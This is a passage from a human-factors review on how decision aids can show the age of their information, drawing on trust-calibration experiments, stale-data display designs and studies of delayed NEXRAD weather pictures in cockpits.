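On the third view, the machine should work out a time limit for every recommendation, such as "Limit for this road: four hours", so that the operator sees what the information's age implies as well as the age itself. A program can calculate the limit faster and more consistently than a busy operator, and it can use records of how long earlier hazards lasted.

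The weak point of this view is that the calculation needs a rate of change. If a designer programs the machine to assume that fog lasts two hours when it really lasts six, every fog warning will be wrong in the same direction, and the operator may never notice. The harm depends on how the machine uses the figure.

### Lowering the stated confidence

The machine could show a confidence that falls as its information ages. It would start with the chance that a report was true when made, then reduce that chance using the half-life. Suppose 80% of patrol reports are true when made and the machine uses a half-life of 12 hours. It would show 80% for a new report, 57% after six hours and 40% after twelve. It needs the time of the observation (not just the time of the report), the accuracy of such reports and the half-life. If the true half-life is three hours, the six-hour figure should be 20%, so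 the machine would keep recommending a detour it should have dropped. If the true half-life is 48 hours, the figure should be 73%, and an operator may reject a sound warning.

No experiment described here tested a machine whose confidence fell as its information aged, but several tested machines whose confidence changed for other reasons. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a program that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the program's overall reliability, while the other half saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls from icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and estimated the program's accuracy more precisely.

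A later experiment found no such benefit. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, asked 131 students to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. For 67 of the students, it also labelled each recommendation "highly" or "somewhat" confident. These students knew that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right, and the labels were accurate.

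The researchers also varied transparency. For half of the missions, everyone saw a sparse display of the weight the program gave to travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. For the other half, the display also showed how the program had scored each vehicle and which conditions, such as rain, it had considered. The table gives the approximate number of good decisions per 100 missions, calculated from the average rates at which participants accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice.

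| | Sparse display | Full display |
|---|---|---|
| **No confidence label** | 82 | 87 |
| **Confidence label** | 83 | 87 |

The full display helped, but the labels made no significant difference overall, although participants paid attention to them. When the program was highly confident, participants accepted 91% of its right recommendations, compared with 87% when it was somewhat confident. But they also rejected only 64% of its wrong ones, compared with 74%. The label therefore changed how often they accepted recommendations without making them better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

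Tatasciore and colleagues say a key difference between the two experiments was how reliable the advice was at each confidence level. In the icing study, they report, the program was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. A pilot could therefore do well by accepting high-confidence advice and rejecting the rest. Some pilots always rejected low-confidence advice, including the quarter of it that was right. In the vehicle study, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so the labels alone never gave participants a reason to reject advice.

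The same difference can arise with age. If the half-life is three hours and every report is true when made, advice is right 89% of the time when the information is half an hour old and 25% of the time when it is six hours old, as in the icing study. The vehicle study's 90% and 60% correspond to ages of about 27 minutes and a little over two hours, both within one half-life. A confidence score that falls with age should therefore, like the age itself, help most when some of the advice is probably wrong.

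The labels could still have helped participants decide when to rely on their own judgment. In practice missions without the program, they chose the better vehicle about 83% of the time. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice and ignored the rest, they could have made about 86 good decisions per 100, roughly three more than they made with the labels and the sparse display. They lost some of those three by overruling the program when it was highly confident. Training people to use the labels might therefore matter as much as providing them.

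Without the labels, the full display raised acceptance of right advice from 85% to 91% but hardly changed rejection of wrong advice (72% and 73%). Neither kind of information did much to reduce incorrect acceptances.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

A program can only give a useful probability if its forecast is good. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* reports an experiment in which people judged weather hazards on a flight path with help from a program that showed the probability of a hazard. The researchers scored their judgements on a scale where 0 means no better than without the program and 1 means perfect. Participants scored 0.41 with a highly accurate version of the program, but only 0.07 with a version about as accurate as current forecasts. Even with help, their judgements matched the real risk much less closely than the program's probabilities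 did.

A wrong figure can also do harm, and people rarely notice the error. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, had 126 people identify the city in a photograph from three choices. Participants answered, saw a program's suggestion and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The program was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its stated confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

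| Average stated confidence | Suggestions adopted | Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction therefore reduced participants' benefit by about two-fifths or more. Only 29% of those with the underconfident program and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised the problem. Most thought the stated confidence was about right.

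A modest mistake about the half-life could produce an error of this size. Suppose the true half-life is ten hours and every report was true when made. After about five hours, the advice is right 70% of the time. A machine that assumed a half-life of 16 hours would show 80%, and one that assumed seven hours would show 60%. Designers are unlikely to know to within a few hours how long roadside bombs remain in place, so such errors are probably hard to avoid.

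Warning people about the error did not solve the problem. In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants during practice whether the program was overconfident or underconfident, and gave them feedback on each answer. About three-quarters now recognised the error. Participants followed the overconfident program's wrong advice less often, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected its correct advice more often, so their results did not significantly improve. A note reading "this program overstates how long fog lasts" might likewise make operators doubt fog warnings that are still good.

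### Expiry, fading and worn cards

An expiry date needs less precision than a percentage. The machine marks advice as expired, or withdraws it, when the information behind it passes an age limit. To set the limit, the designer must know the half-life of the information and how harmful each kind of mistake is. With a half-life of three hours and equally harmful mistakes, the limit is three hours. If the half-life is really 48 hours, advice is still right 96% of the time when it expires at three hours. If the designer instead sets a 48-hour limit for a hazard with a three-hour half-life, day-old advice will still look valid, although it is right less than 1% of the time.

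Withdrawing old advice is riskier than marking it as old, because the operator no longer knows that there was a report. If the machine withdraws a bomb warning too early, the convoy goes back to the original road and may drive past the bomb. Withdrawing a recommendation to use a road that a patrol found clear is safer, if the operator has another way through. A designer could therefore have the machine withdraw old recommendations of clear roads, but keep old warnings and mark them as old.

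A fading symbol changes gradually, so advice doesn't switch from good to bad at a single moment. The machine needs the observation time and a fading schedule. If the schedule is too fast or too slow, an operator can still tell which of two fog reports is older, because it is fainter. But the operator will be misled when comparing different hazards, for example if bomb reports fade as quickly as fog reports. An "old" flag takes up less of the display but has the same weakness as an expiry date, because it appears at one fixed age.

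von Kelsch, Kane and Muller (2017), in *Techniques for Managing Stale Mission Information through Card-Based Interfaces*, combined several of these ideas for pilots planning missions. Existing planning tools did not show how old their data were, so users had to find and correct outdated values themselves. The researchers designed a workspace of digital cards that could show wear and tear as a physical card does. A worn card is an implicit cue, because it suggests that the pilot should check the contents without stating why. An expiry date is an explicit cue, since it gives the period for which the information is valid.

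Other cues worked at different levels of detail. An icon beside a card's title could show that several items inside were out of date, and highlighting could mark a single stale value. The designers also considered changing the card's border thickness or texture, background colour and position on the screen.

The two main cues, wear and an expiry date, would fail in different ways. Wear can show age alone, so a designer can use it without knowing how fast the data change, but the pilot then has to judge whether the information on a worn card is still good. An expiry date spares the pilot that judgment, but it is reliable only if the assumed period is right. Either cue could mislead if the software started counting when a pilot created the card, because a new card with weather copied from last week's mission would look fresh.

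Von Kelsch and colleagues describe no controlled test of the designs, only "preliminary informal evaluations" of how usable and useful the cards were. They predicted fewer errors and more efficient planning. The cards also displayed information without recommending anything, so even a successful test would not have shown whether wear or expiry dates help people judge a machine's advice.

### Interrupting only when age matters

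The machine could interrupt only when the age of the information changes what the operator should do, instead of showing a cue all the time. For example, it could stay silent while a fog report is fresh and warn the operator when the report passes its limit. This requires the same half-life and costs as an expiry date. It also requires some estimate of what the operator is about to do, because a warning doesn't help someone who has already rejected the advice. If the assumed half-life is too long, the warning comes late and the operator may take the silence as a sign that the advice is still good. If it is too short, the operator gets needless warnings and may start to ignore them.

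In *Situational Cueing for Trust Calibration in Automated Systems*, a 2022 MIT thesis, Forsey-Smerek tested cues of this general kind, which appeared when a change in the task or surroundings should alter how far a person trusted the machine. The 64 participants worked in a simulated mission and generally found the cues "helpful but not required", but found them less useful when they came too often. Problems in running the experiment prevented firm conclusions about whether the cues improved calibration, so the thesis is better evidence about how often to interrupt than about whether to do so. Participants' mistaken ideas of how the system worked also affected their calibration, and a well-timed cue would not necessarily correct those ideas.

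*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) provides stronger evidence. In this online experiment, 116 people guided a simulated drone along a road with 30 checkpoints. At each one, they could let the drone look for potholes automatically or inspect a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather and 50% in bad weather. The researchers designed the photographs so that people would be right more than 75% of the time, which made manual inspection the better choice in bad weather.

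An indicator on the screen always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was, but participants who had only the indicator did not change their behaviour when they were relying on the drone too much. The other participants also got a cue when they chose automatic inspection although manual inspection was better, if they had made the same mistake at one or both of the previous two checkpoints. Depending on the group, the cue was a red warning triangle, a falling tone, a short written warning or a drone with cartoon eyes. The cues significantly changed people's choices, and one of the groups with cues became significantly better than the group without them at telling when to rely on the drone.

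This is fairly good evidence for interrupting people who have stopped responding to a permanent display. But the experimenters controlled the weather, so the program could identify exactly when the automatic inspection had become unreliable, which a route planner with the wrong half-life could not do. The method also reacts only after a person has wrongly relied on the machine more than once, so it would miss the first mistake, which may be the one that matters in a convoy.

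Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, tried to intervene before people made a mistake. For each image in a series, people either read the distorted characters themselves or handed the image to a program, whose confidence served as the cue. A second program predicted how likely the person was to hand over each image with and without the cue, and compared both predictions with the chance that the first program would be right.

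In one case, that chance was 85%. The predicted chance that the person would hand over the image was 66% with the cue and 35% without it. Showing the cue would reduce the gap from about 50 points to 20, so the program showed it, and the person correctly handed over the image. The designers could make cues rarer by raising the threshold for how much the cue had to help.

The researchers trained the prediction program on 151 people and tested the method on 52 others, whom they compared with people who had received cues at random. People with random cues made worse choices as the number of cues fell, but the number made little difference when the program selected the cues. The random-cue group came from the earlier training data, so the researchers had not assigned participants to the two conditions at the same time.

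The method sometimes failed. One participant stopped using the reading program after seeing it make three mistakes in a row. For a later image, the prediction program still estimated about a 96% chance that the participant would hand the image over, with or without the cue, and showed no cue. The participant read the image themselves, although the reading program would have got it right. A route planner could make the same kind of error with an operator who had just followed an out-of-date warning. It would need to predict both how long the hazard lasts and how this operator treats old reports, and an error in either prediction could make it fail to show a cue when one is needed.

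### Fetching fresh data

If the machine can get new information before it gives its advice, the operator may not have to judge the old report. For example, the route planner could send a drone over the road or request a new report from a nearby unit. To do this, it needs data on who can check, how long that will take and how serious a mistake would be.

Suppose either kind of mistake loses 30 minutes, a check takes five minutes and always gives the right answer, and every report was true when made. Let q(a) be the chance that advice based on information of age *a* is right. Without a check, the chance that the best decision is wrong is the smaller of q(a) and 1 − q(a), and a check is worthwhile when that chance is above one in six. If q(a) halves every three hours, the machine should check reports between about 47 minutes and 7 hours 45 minutes old. Newer reports are probably right and older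 ones probably wrong, so a check is less likely to change the decision. The machine should therefore give priority to reports whose q(a) is closest to one half, which are not necessarily the oldest.

A wrong half-life still matters, especially one that is too long. A machine set to 12 hours would not start checking until the report was more than three hours old, when over half of such reports would be out of date. With too short a half-life, it would waste some time checking new reports but would still get correct information about the road. A designer who is unsure of the rate can therefore choose a shorter half-life so that the machine checks early, as long as checks take little time. The machine must also confirm that each answer comes from a new observation, not the original sighting passed on again.

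Fresh observations could also help the machine correct its half-life. In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) used an algorithm that learns from past outcomes which choice works best in which circumstances, then indicates whether to trust each opinion in a new case. On three existing datasets of decisions made with AI, following the indicator increased total reward by 10 to 38%. The researchers did not test whether people would follow it in a live task.

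Such an algorithm, if given age as an input, might learn how quickly advice becomes unreliable, so nobody would have to specify a half-life. It would need data on how the advice turned out, which is difficult to get when people follow warnings. A convoy that takes the detour doesn't find out whether the bomb was still on the original road. Unless somebody checks the avoided roads, the algorithm will learn mainly from warnings that operators rejected, which may be unusual cases.

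### When the operator knows better

A score can hide the age of the report behind it when an operator needs to know it. Suppose the screen reads "60% likely that the bomb is still there" and the operator hears on the radio that engineers cleared the road two hours ago. The 60% could come from an old report by a reliable patrol or a recent report by an unreliable one, so the operator can't tell whether the bomb was sighted before or after the clearance.

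Hiding the facts behind advice may also make the machine's mistakes more harmful. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display, which described the icing, and nine had a command display, which told them what to do. Both displays helped when their information was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid, and the drop in performance was particularly large with the command display. A confidence score is less forceful than a command, but it too gives the operator a conclusion instead of the facts.

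Designers could show both the score and the age, but the vehicle experiment did not test this combination because no participant saw an age. Participants who had the full display made about 87 good decisions per 100 with or without the confidence label, so adding the label to an explanation had no measurable effect there. Those participants also had no outside news, which might have made the explanation more valuable.

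A screen that shows both the score and the age of the information should also make clear that the score already allows for age, so that the operator doesn't discount the advice twice. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* cites a 2011 study by Lim and Dey in which people's trust fell significantly when they saw that a program's inputs were highly uncertain. The message could read "50% likely to be there, allowing for age; last seen at 02:00". An operator with no other information could use the percentage, and one who knew that engineers had cleared the road at noon could disregard it.

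## Do people notice the age and read it correctly? Weather displays, position maps and dated answers

A message such as "last seen at 02:00" helps only an operator who looks at it, works out how long ago that was and knows what happened at 02:00. The operator then has to judge what may have changed since. Pilots of small aircraft have faced this problem for more than twenty years, because their cockpit screens show weather radar images that are several minutes old and labelled with a time or an age. The screens give no advice, so pilots have to decide for themselves whether to change route or turn back, whereas a convoy operator receives a finished proposal.

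### A label that counts from the wrong moment

The pictures come from NEXRAD (Next Generation Radar), the US network of ground weather radars. A provider combines scans from many radars into one picture, called a mosaic, and transmits it to aircraft. The NTSB (2012), the US board that investigates transport accidents, warned pilots in a safety alert that the age label on these pictures can mislead them. The label gives the time since the provider created the mosaic, but the weather shown is always older than that.

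*Use of a Data-Linked Weather Information Display and Effects on Pilot Navigation*, a report for NASA by Yuchnovicz, Novacek and colleagues (2001), describes how the delay builds up in stages. Each radar takes about six minutes to complete a scan. Computers then process the scans and merge them into a national picture, or mosaic, which may have to wait to be transmitted. AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, adds that providers build the mosaic at intervals. A scan that finishes just after one mosaic has gone out must wait for the next.

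The table follows the data from one radar. Apart from the length of the scan, the times are invented.

| Time | Event | Age on the label | Real age of this radar's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | The radar begins its scan | | |
| 14:06 | The radar finishes its scan | | 0 to 6 minutes |
| 14:10 | The provider completes the mosaic | 0 minutes | 4 to 10 minutes |
| 14:12 | The aircraft receives the picture | 2 minutes | 6 to 12 minutes |
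| 14:15 | The pilot looks at the screen | 5 minutes | 9 to 15 minutes |

The label counts the minutes correctly but starts too late, like the time of report in the convoy messages. The hidden part of the delay (4 to 10 minutes here) stays the same however long the picture is on the screen, so a pilot can't discover it by watching the label.

A mosaic also has no single age, because its radars finish scanning at different times. *Effect of Age of Radar Information on Pilot's Weather Related Judgment* (Hua, 2014), a dissertation on this problem, describes a convention of labelling the picture with the time of its newest data, whereas in the NTSB's account the label gives the time the mosaic was created. Under either convention, some of the weather is older than the label indicates. For safety, a designer could print the time of the oldest scan instead, but pilots would then sometimes think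 the weather was older than it was.

According to the NTSB, the weather shown can in extreme cases be 15 to 20 minutes older than the label indicates, though the maximum varies between services and providers. A storm moving at 40 knots (nautical miles per hour) covers 10 to 13 nautical miles in that time. Hua cites official US guidance that pilots should stay at least 20 nautical miles from thunderstorms with intense radar echoes, so the hidden delay alone could use up half of that margin or more.

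How much the age of weather information matters depends on what the pilot is doing. In *Tactical vs. strategic behavior*, Latorella and Chamberlain (2002) describe interviews in which pilots associated strategic behaviour with prediction and planning, and tactical behaviour with carrying out immediate tasks. A pilot planning a wide detour around a line of storms an hour ahead can tolerate a ten-mile error, but a pilot looking for a gap between two storms can't, because the gap may have moved or closed.

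### Two accidents

The alert cites two fatal accidents in which the weather pictures were labelled one minute old but were up to five to eight minutes old, according to ATC Network's *NTSB issues safety alert to pilots on limitations of in-cockpit weather radar*.

On 25 March 2010, a helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee. In Hua's account, the pilot was trying to get back to base and, about halfway through the flight, received a radar picture showing severe weather about seven miles from the base. The picture was five minutes old, and the weather was reaching the base at about the time the picture appeared on the screen.

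A storm that covers seven miles in five minutes is moving at 84 miles an hour, so this one may also have been growing towards the base. Even if the pilot had known that speed, the label would have led to the wrong answer, because allowing for one minute of movement puts the storm 5.6 miles from the base when it was already there.

The other accident happened on 19 December 2011 near Bryan, Texas. The pilot had changed course to avoid bad weather and had probably received several updated radar pictures. Near the end of the flight he flew into a developing rain shower, while his screen probably showed him clear of the rain. Knowing the picture's correct age would not have been enough to locate the danger, because a pilot can't estimate where a shower has moved if the picture doesn't show it. Relying on an empty area in an old radar picture is therefore as risky as relying on a patrol's old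 report of a clear road.

The abstract of Hua's dissertation attributes both accidents to delayed radar information, but the NTSB was more cautious in its alert, writing that radar pictures were "available to pilots" who were flying near fast-moving storms. Reconstructing what a screen showed can't establish whether the pilot read the label, or would have turned back if it had shown "6 minutes".

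The label in these accidents was still very easy to read. A pilot who saw "1 minute" didn't have to subtract anything and had no obvious reason to doubt the picture. Clear presentation may therefore make it more dangerous to count the age from the wrong moment, since a pilot who has to compare two clock times at least thinks about the delay.

A writer for Aviation Week doubts that any current pilot is unaware of the delay in NEXRAD weather pictures, but found 13 accidents in the NTSB's database in which the analysis mentions NEXRAD. In eight of them, the pilot lost control in flight. These accidents suggest that pilots can know about a delay in general and still fail to allow for it. The count doesn't show that the pictures cause accidents, because it leaves out the flights on which they helped a pilot avoid a storm.

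### Old pictures in a simulator

Yuchnovicz and colleagues studied how pilots dealt with the delay. They put 25 pilots, all qualified to fly by instruments, in a simulator of a single-engine aircraft. Thirteen had a screen that showed radar pictures and text weather reports but offered no advice, and the other 12 had no screen. Both groups could get weather information by radio.

The task was an emergency delivery in thick cloud. Each pilot took off from Newport News, Virginia, with insulin on board, and was supposed to collect a second medicine in Richmond before flying on to a patient at Wallops Island. The radar pictures came from real storms. Each picture showed a clock time, and was seven minutes old when it appeared and 14 minutes old when the next one replaced it. The researchers told the pilots twice how old the pictures would be and that they should compare the time on the picture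 with the cockpit clock.

The approach to Richmond tested how pilots handled the age of the picture. A thunderstorm was moving towards the airport at about 40 knots, so it was closer than the screen showed. Abandoning the approach early enough counted as a good decision. On the second leg, two storms lay either side of the direct route, with a tempting 10 to 12 mile gap between them. These storms hardly moved, so this leg mainly tested whether pilots could judge positions and distances.

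| Decision | With the screen | Without the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **Richmond** (moving storm) | 6 good, 7 poor | 6 good, 6 poor |
| **Wallops Island** (almost stationary storms) | 5 good, 7 poor | 11 good, 1 poor |

At Richmond the screen made no measurable difference, although with so few pilots only a very large effect would have shown up. At Wallops Island, the pilots with the screen did significantly worse. Eight of those 12 used it as their main source, while all but one of the pilots without it relied on the air traffic controller to get around the storms. The controller's radar picture was always seven minutes newer than the one in the cockpit. The vivid cockpit picture seems to have drawn pilots away from a better source, but its age can't explain the poor decisions at Wallops Island, since the storms there barely moved.

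In interviews afterwards, many pilots said they had known about the delay at the start of the flight but soon began to treat the picture as live. Most did not consistently work out how old it was. Some ignored the delay because they were busy, and others assumed it was always the same.

Two pilots said they considered weather information 7 to 14 minutes old to be real time, compared with a preflight chart that could be hours old. They judged its age against other information they were used to, when they should have judged it against the speed of the storm. Similarly, a convoy operator who has seen several reports that are four or six hours old might think a one-hour-old report of fog is fresh, even if fog in that valley seldom lasts an hour.

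When the age of the picture varies little, a pilot can correct for most of the delay by assuming a constant age. At 40 knots, the storm moved 4.7 nautical miles in seven minutes and 9.3 in 14, so a pilot who treated the picture as live would be wrong by those distances. A pilot who always assumed the picture was ten minutes old would move the storm forward by 6.7 nautical miles and be wrong by at most 2.7. Reading each time stamp would add only a little to the benefit of remembering that there is a delay.

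The report gives conflicting accounts of how well the pilots applied such shortcuts. According to its results, most of those who allowed for an average delay misjudged how far the storm had moved. According to its recommendations, however, the pilots who were aware of the delay "used the information correctly". The first account is easier to believe, because the screen showed neither the storm's speed nor its direction.

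The study has other limits. The researchers had no eye tracker, so they relied on what pilots remembered about looking at the time. No group saw the pictures without a time stamp, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Pilots also had trouble finding their own position on the screen. Half of them overestimated their distance from a storm by a factor of two to four, which could have led to a bad decision even if they had read the picture's age correctly.

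### Dated text reports

The pilots with the screen could also call up METARs, which are coded weather reports that airports normally issue once an hour. The researchers warned them twice that these reports could be an hour old and told them to check the time of issue. Eight of 12 pilots opened the reports at least once on the way to Richmond, but most did not know how old the reports were.

During the flight, the weather at Richmond worsened enough for the airport to issue a special report, and the symbol on the screen changed to show that pilots could no longer land by sight. Only one pilot noticed the change, and he had already decided to go elsewhere.

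Pilots said that METARs were not very timely and that they generally didn't consult them when making decisions. They seem to have judged the reports by their usual age and so missed a recent one. This is the opposite of treating an old radar picture as live, and with a machine's advice it would lead operators to wrongly reject recommendations. Showing each report's age is meant to prevent both errors, but it can only do so if the reader looks at the report again. A pilot who has already read the Richmond report needs some signal that a newer one has replaced it.

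### A live position on an old picture

One obvious improvement was to show the aircraft's position on the weather map. However, the aircraft's symbol is live, while the storms around it are several minutes old. The first NASA report acknowledged that this mismatch was a concern but recommended showing the aircraft anyway, partly because pilots said they would take the age of the weather into account.

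Novacek, Burgess and colleagues (2001), in *The Effect of Ownship Information and NexRad Resolution on Pilot Decision Making*, tested the idea with 24 pilots on the same flight. All of them saw their own position on the weather display, which again only provided information. Half of the pilots saw the weather drawn in squares 4 km across, and the other half saw squares 8 km across, which made the storms look coarser.

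| Display | Good decisions at Richmond | Good decisions at Wallops Island |
|---|---|---|
| No screen (first experiment) | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Small squares, own position not shown (first experiment) | 6 of 13 | 5 of 12 |
| Small squares, own position shown | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Large squares, own position shown | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

Showing the aircraft's position did not improve decisions with the small squares, although this compares pilots from separate experiments. The poor decisions in the first study were therefore probably not due only to difficulty finding the aircraft on the map. Novacek and colleagues still list wrong assumptions about the age of the weather information among the pilots' difficulties.

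Pilots with the coarser picture, made up of large squares, did best at Richmond, where the storm was moving. More of them saw that the weather was getting worse and turned away without trying to land. The difference between large and small squares (p < 0.10) falls short of the usual standard of significance, so it may be due to chance. But Novacek and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that a coarse picture leaves pilots less certain where the danger is. Hua describes a similar result from Beringer and Ball, who found that pilots with sharper radar pictures tended to fly closer to storms.

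An old but sharp picture of a storm shows a precise edge in a place the storm has since left. Coarse squares give the pilot no exact edge to fly along. Pilots may therefore learn from a blurred picture, but not from the time stamp, that they shouldn't trust the storm's position to within a few miles. A simpler explanation is that large squares make a storm look bigger and so closer to the aircraft. Either way, the squares stayed the same size as the picture aged, so they could make pilots more careful in general but could not show them which pictures were oldest.

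### Minutes, a clock face or a time of day

Many pilots in the first NASA study said that an age indicator would have saved them the effort of comparing two times. Some suggested a symbol that changed size or shape as the picture aged. Among manufacturers' systems, Hua found one that showed the elapsed time after a minus sign, others that printed the time of issue, and one that changed the colour of its buttons to show how recent each product was.

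Hua then compared three formats in an experiment with 21 students, who were not pilots. The students saw two radar pictures side by side and had to click on the more recent one. The pictures showed the age as elapsed minutes ("-3mins"), as a red area between two hands on a clock face, or as the observation time and the current time in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the standard time in aviation. Each student made 45 comparisons with each format. The pictures came with no advice, and the students didn't have to interpret the weather.

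| Format | Correct, ages of 1–9 minutes | Correct, 10–19 minutes | Correct, 20–29 minutes | Correct overall | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed minutes | 96% | 94% | 90% | 93% | 2.0 s |
| Clock face | 84% | 81% | 59% | 75% | 2.6 s |
| Two UTC times | 79% | 69% | 75% | 74% | 3.4 s |

(The dissertation prints 9.48% for elapsed minutes at the longest ages, but its averages imply about 90%.)

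Elapsed minutes were clearly the easiest to read. With times of day, which resemble what the NASA pilots had, students picked the wrong picture about a quarter of the time, even though they had nothing else to do. The clock face worked fairly well for short delays, but at 20 minutes or more students did little better than chance (50%), because the red areas were all large and hard to compare. Other displays that show age as a growing shape will probably have the same problem with old information, where a mistake is likely to matter most.

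This experiment measured how well people can read an age when told to look at it, not whether they use it during a flight. According to Hua, about half of the participants in Latorella and Chamberlain's *Graphical Weather Information System Evaluation* (2002) did not use the age of the radar picture in their decisions, although on average they agreed that the age was fairly easy to see. That display gave the age in hours and minutes. A clearer format can therefore solve only part of the problem.

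Elapsed minutes are also harder to use when the operator has to compare the display with a report from another source. A pilot who hears by radio that a storm reached the airport at 14:05 can compare that directly with a picture marked 14:00, but has to subtract first if the picture is marked "12 minutes". Hua's task didn't include such a comparison. Showing both the elapsed time and the time of observation would let operators read the age and compare reports without subtracting, but would take up some screen space.

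### Working out where the storm is now

A pilot who notices the age, reads it correctly and knows that it is counted from the radar scan still has to convert minutes into miles. If a picture that is 20 minutes old shows a storm 30 nautical miles ahead, and the storm is moving towards the aircraft at 45 knots, it is now 15 nautical miles away. An aircraft flying towards it at 150 knots will meet it in under five minutes, but a pilot who takes the picture as live will expect to have more than nine.

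Hua's second experiment tested this step with about 30 pilots and student pilots, roughly half of whom were qualified to fly by instruments. They saw 54 radar displays, each marked with its age in elapsed minutes (5, 10 or 20). Storm speeds ranged from 20 to more than 50 knots. Some displays were animations that ended with the latest picture, and others were still pictures with an arrow showing the storm's speed and direction. The displays again gave no advice.

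For each display, participants clicked where they thought the storm was now, estimated its current distance from the aircraft, and estimated how far away it would be later. Hua reports that the delay made their judgements worse. When the delay was below ten minutes and the storm was slower than 50 knots, they overestimated the storm's current location, which appears to mean they placed it too far forward, and underestimated its current distance from the aircraft. These errors are on the safe side, because a pilot who thinks a storm is nearer than it is will turn away sooner.

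Participants' estimates of the future distance were less safe. When the delay was long and the storm was moving fast, they expected the storm to be farther away than it would be. These are the cases where the age matters most, and they don't fit Hua's description of the participants' approach as conservative. The fastest storms moved 16 to 20 nautical miles in 20 minutes, so a pilot who allowed for only half of that movement would be wrong by 8 to 10 nautical miles.

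The experiment shows that people can misjudge what the age of information means for a fast-moving hazard, even when they have the correct age in the format that is easiest to read. All of the participants saw the age, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse they would have done without it. They also did the task at a computer, without having to fly an aircraft at the same time.

A radar loop shows where a storm has been, and even its last frame is several minutes old. Animating the storm's movement doesn't necessarily make people more aware of this delay. Burgess and Thomas (2004), as summarised by Hua, compared radar loops with a display that forecast storm movement. Both helped pilots understand where the storms were and which way they were going, but there was no significant difference between the displays in how well pilots understood the delay or how good their decisions were.

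Hua concludes that training could help pilots use delayed pictures to estimate a storm's current position, and Yuchnovicz and colleagues also call for substantial training. None of these experiments compared trained pilots with untrained ones. The pilots in the first NASA study had two briefings about the delay and a hands-on session with the screen, but many still treated the picture as live once they were busy. More reminders of the same kind would probably help little. Practice at estimating a storm's current position, with feedback on where it really was, would address the error Hua measured, but pilots would still have to remember to make the estimate in flight.

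## Does the added information cost attention and time?

A pilot who spends several seconds working out where a storm has moved can't use those seconds to watch the instruments or listen to the controller. Everything on a display takes time and attention to read, so an extra reason, forecast or timestamp might help an operator judge one recommendation but make them worse at the rest of the job.

Most of the evidence on this trade-off comes from transparency experiments, in which researchers added reasons or forecasts to what the machine showed. Of the experiments discussed below, only the convoy experiment added a time.

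### Where the cost could appear

Suppose an operator normally spends 30 seconds on each recommendation, and a new item takes three seconds to read. If the operator has time to spare, each decision will take 33 seconds. If other work is waiting, the operator may spend three seconds less watching the camera views and could miss a threat. The operator could also keep to 30 seconds by checking the map less carefully, and so accept more wrong advice.

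A workload questionnaire could miss that an operator is neglecting cameras or checking advice carelessly, because the operator is fully busy with or without the added information. The workload score could even fall, since accepting an explanation takes less effort than checking it. To detect these effects, an experimenter also has to measure how long decisions take, how well operators do their other tasks and how often they catch wrong advice.

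An added item can also save time if it spares the operator some work. For example, with a label reading "12 minutes", a pilot doesn't have to compare two clock times.

### An experiment that found no cost

The most favourable result comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants sent uninhabited vehicles on eight missions with each of three displays. For every mission, a program recommended one plan and offered an alternative. In three of the eight, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or intelligence reports.

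The simplest display showed only the plan. The next added the program's reasons, in a text box and a diagram of the factors it used. The fullest display also listed uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The table's acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara (2017), *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, a review for the Australian defence department, and the last column is calculated from those rates.

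| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Good decisions in eight missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | 5.5 |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 6.4 |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 6.9 |

Participants did not take longer or report a higher workload with the fuller displays, and an objective measure of workload did not rise either. Each person used all three displays, so differences between people did not distort the comparison. However, Bhaskara describes participants monitoring the vehicles and reading intelligence messages before each mission arrived, so they may have had little else to do while deciding. An experiment like this could easily miss time or attention that the fuller displays take from other tasks.

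### Slower decisions in the vehicle task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have measured decision times in several versions of the vehicle task from their 2024 experiment on confidence labels. In the task, students choose the better of two vehicles for a mission, allowing for conditions such as traffic on each route.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of extra information from the effect of receiving a recommendation. Each of the 142 participants completed 60 missions with a program's recommendation, which was right 82.5% of the time, and 60 without one. One group saw no extra information, another saw bars with the program's final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the program had calculated those scores. The table averages results across missions with and without recommendations.

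| Extra information | Time for a correct decision | Workload (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 s | 51.3 |
| Final scores | 19.9 s | 59.3 |
| Final scores and how the program calculated them | 15.7 s | 52.9 |

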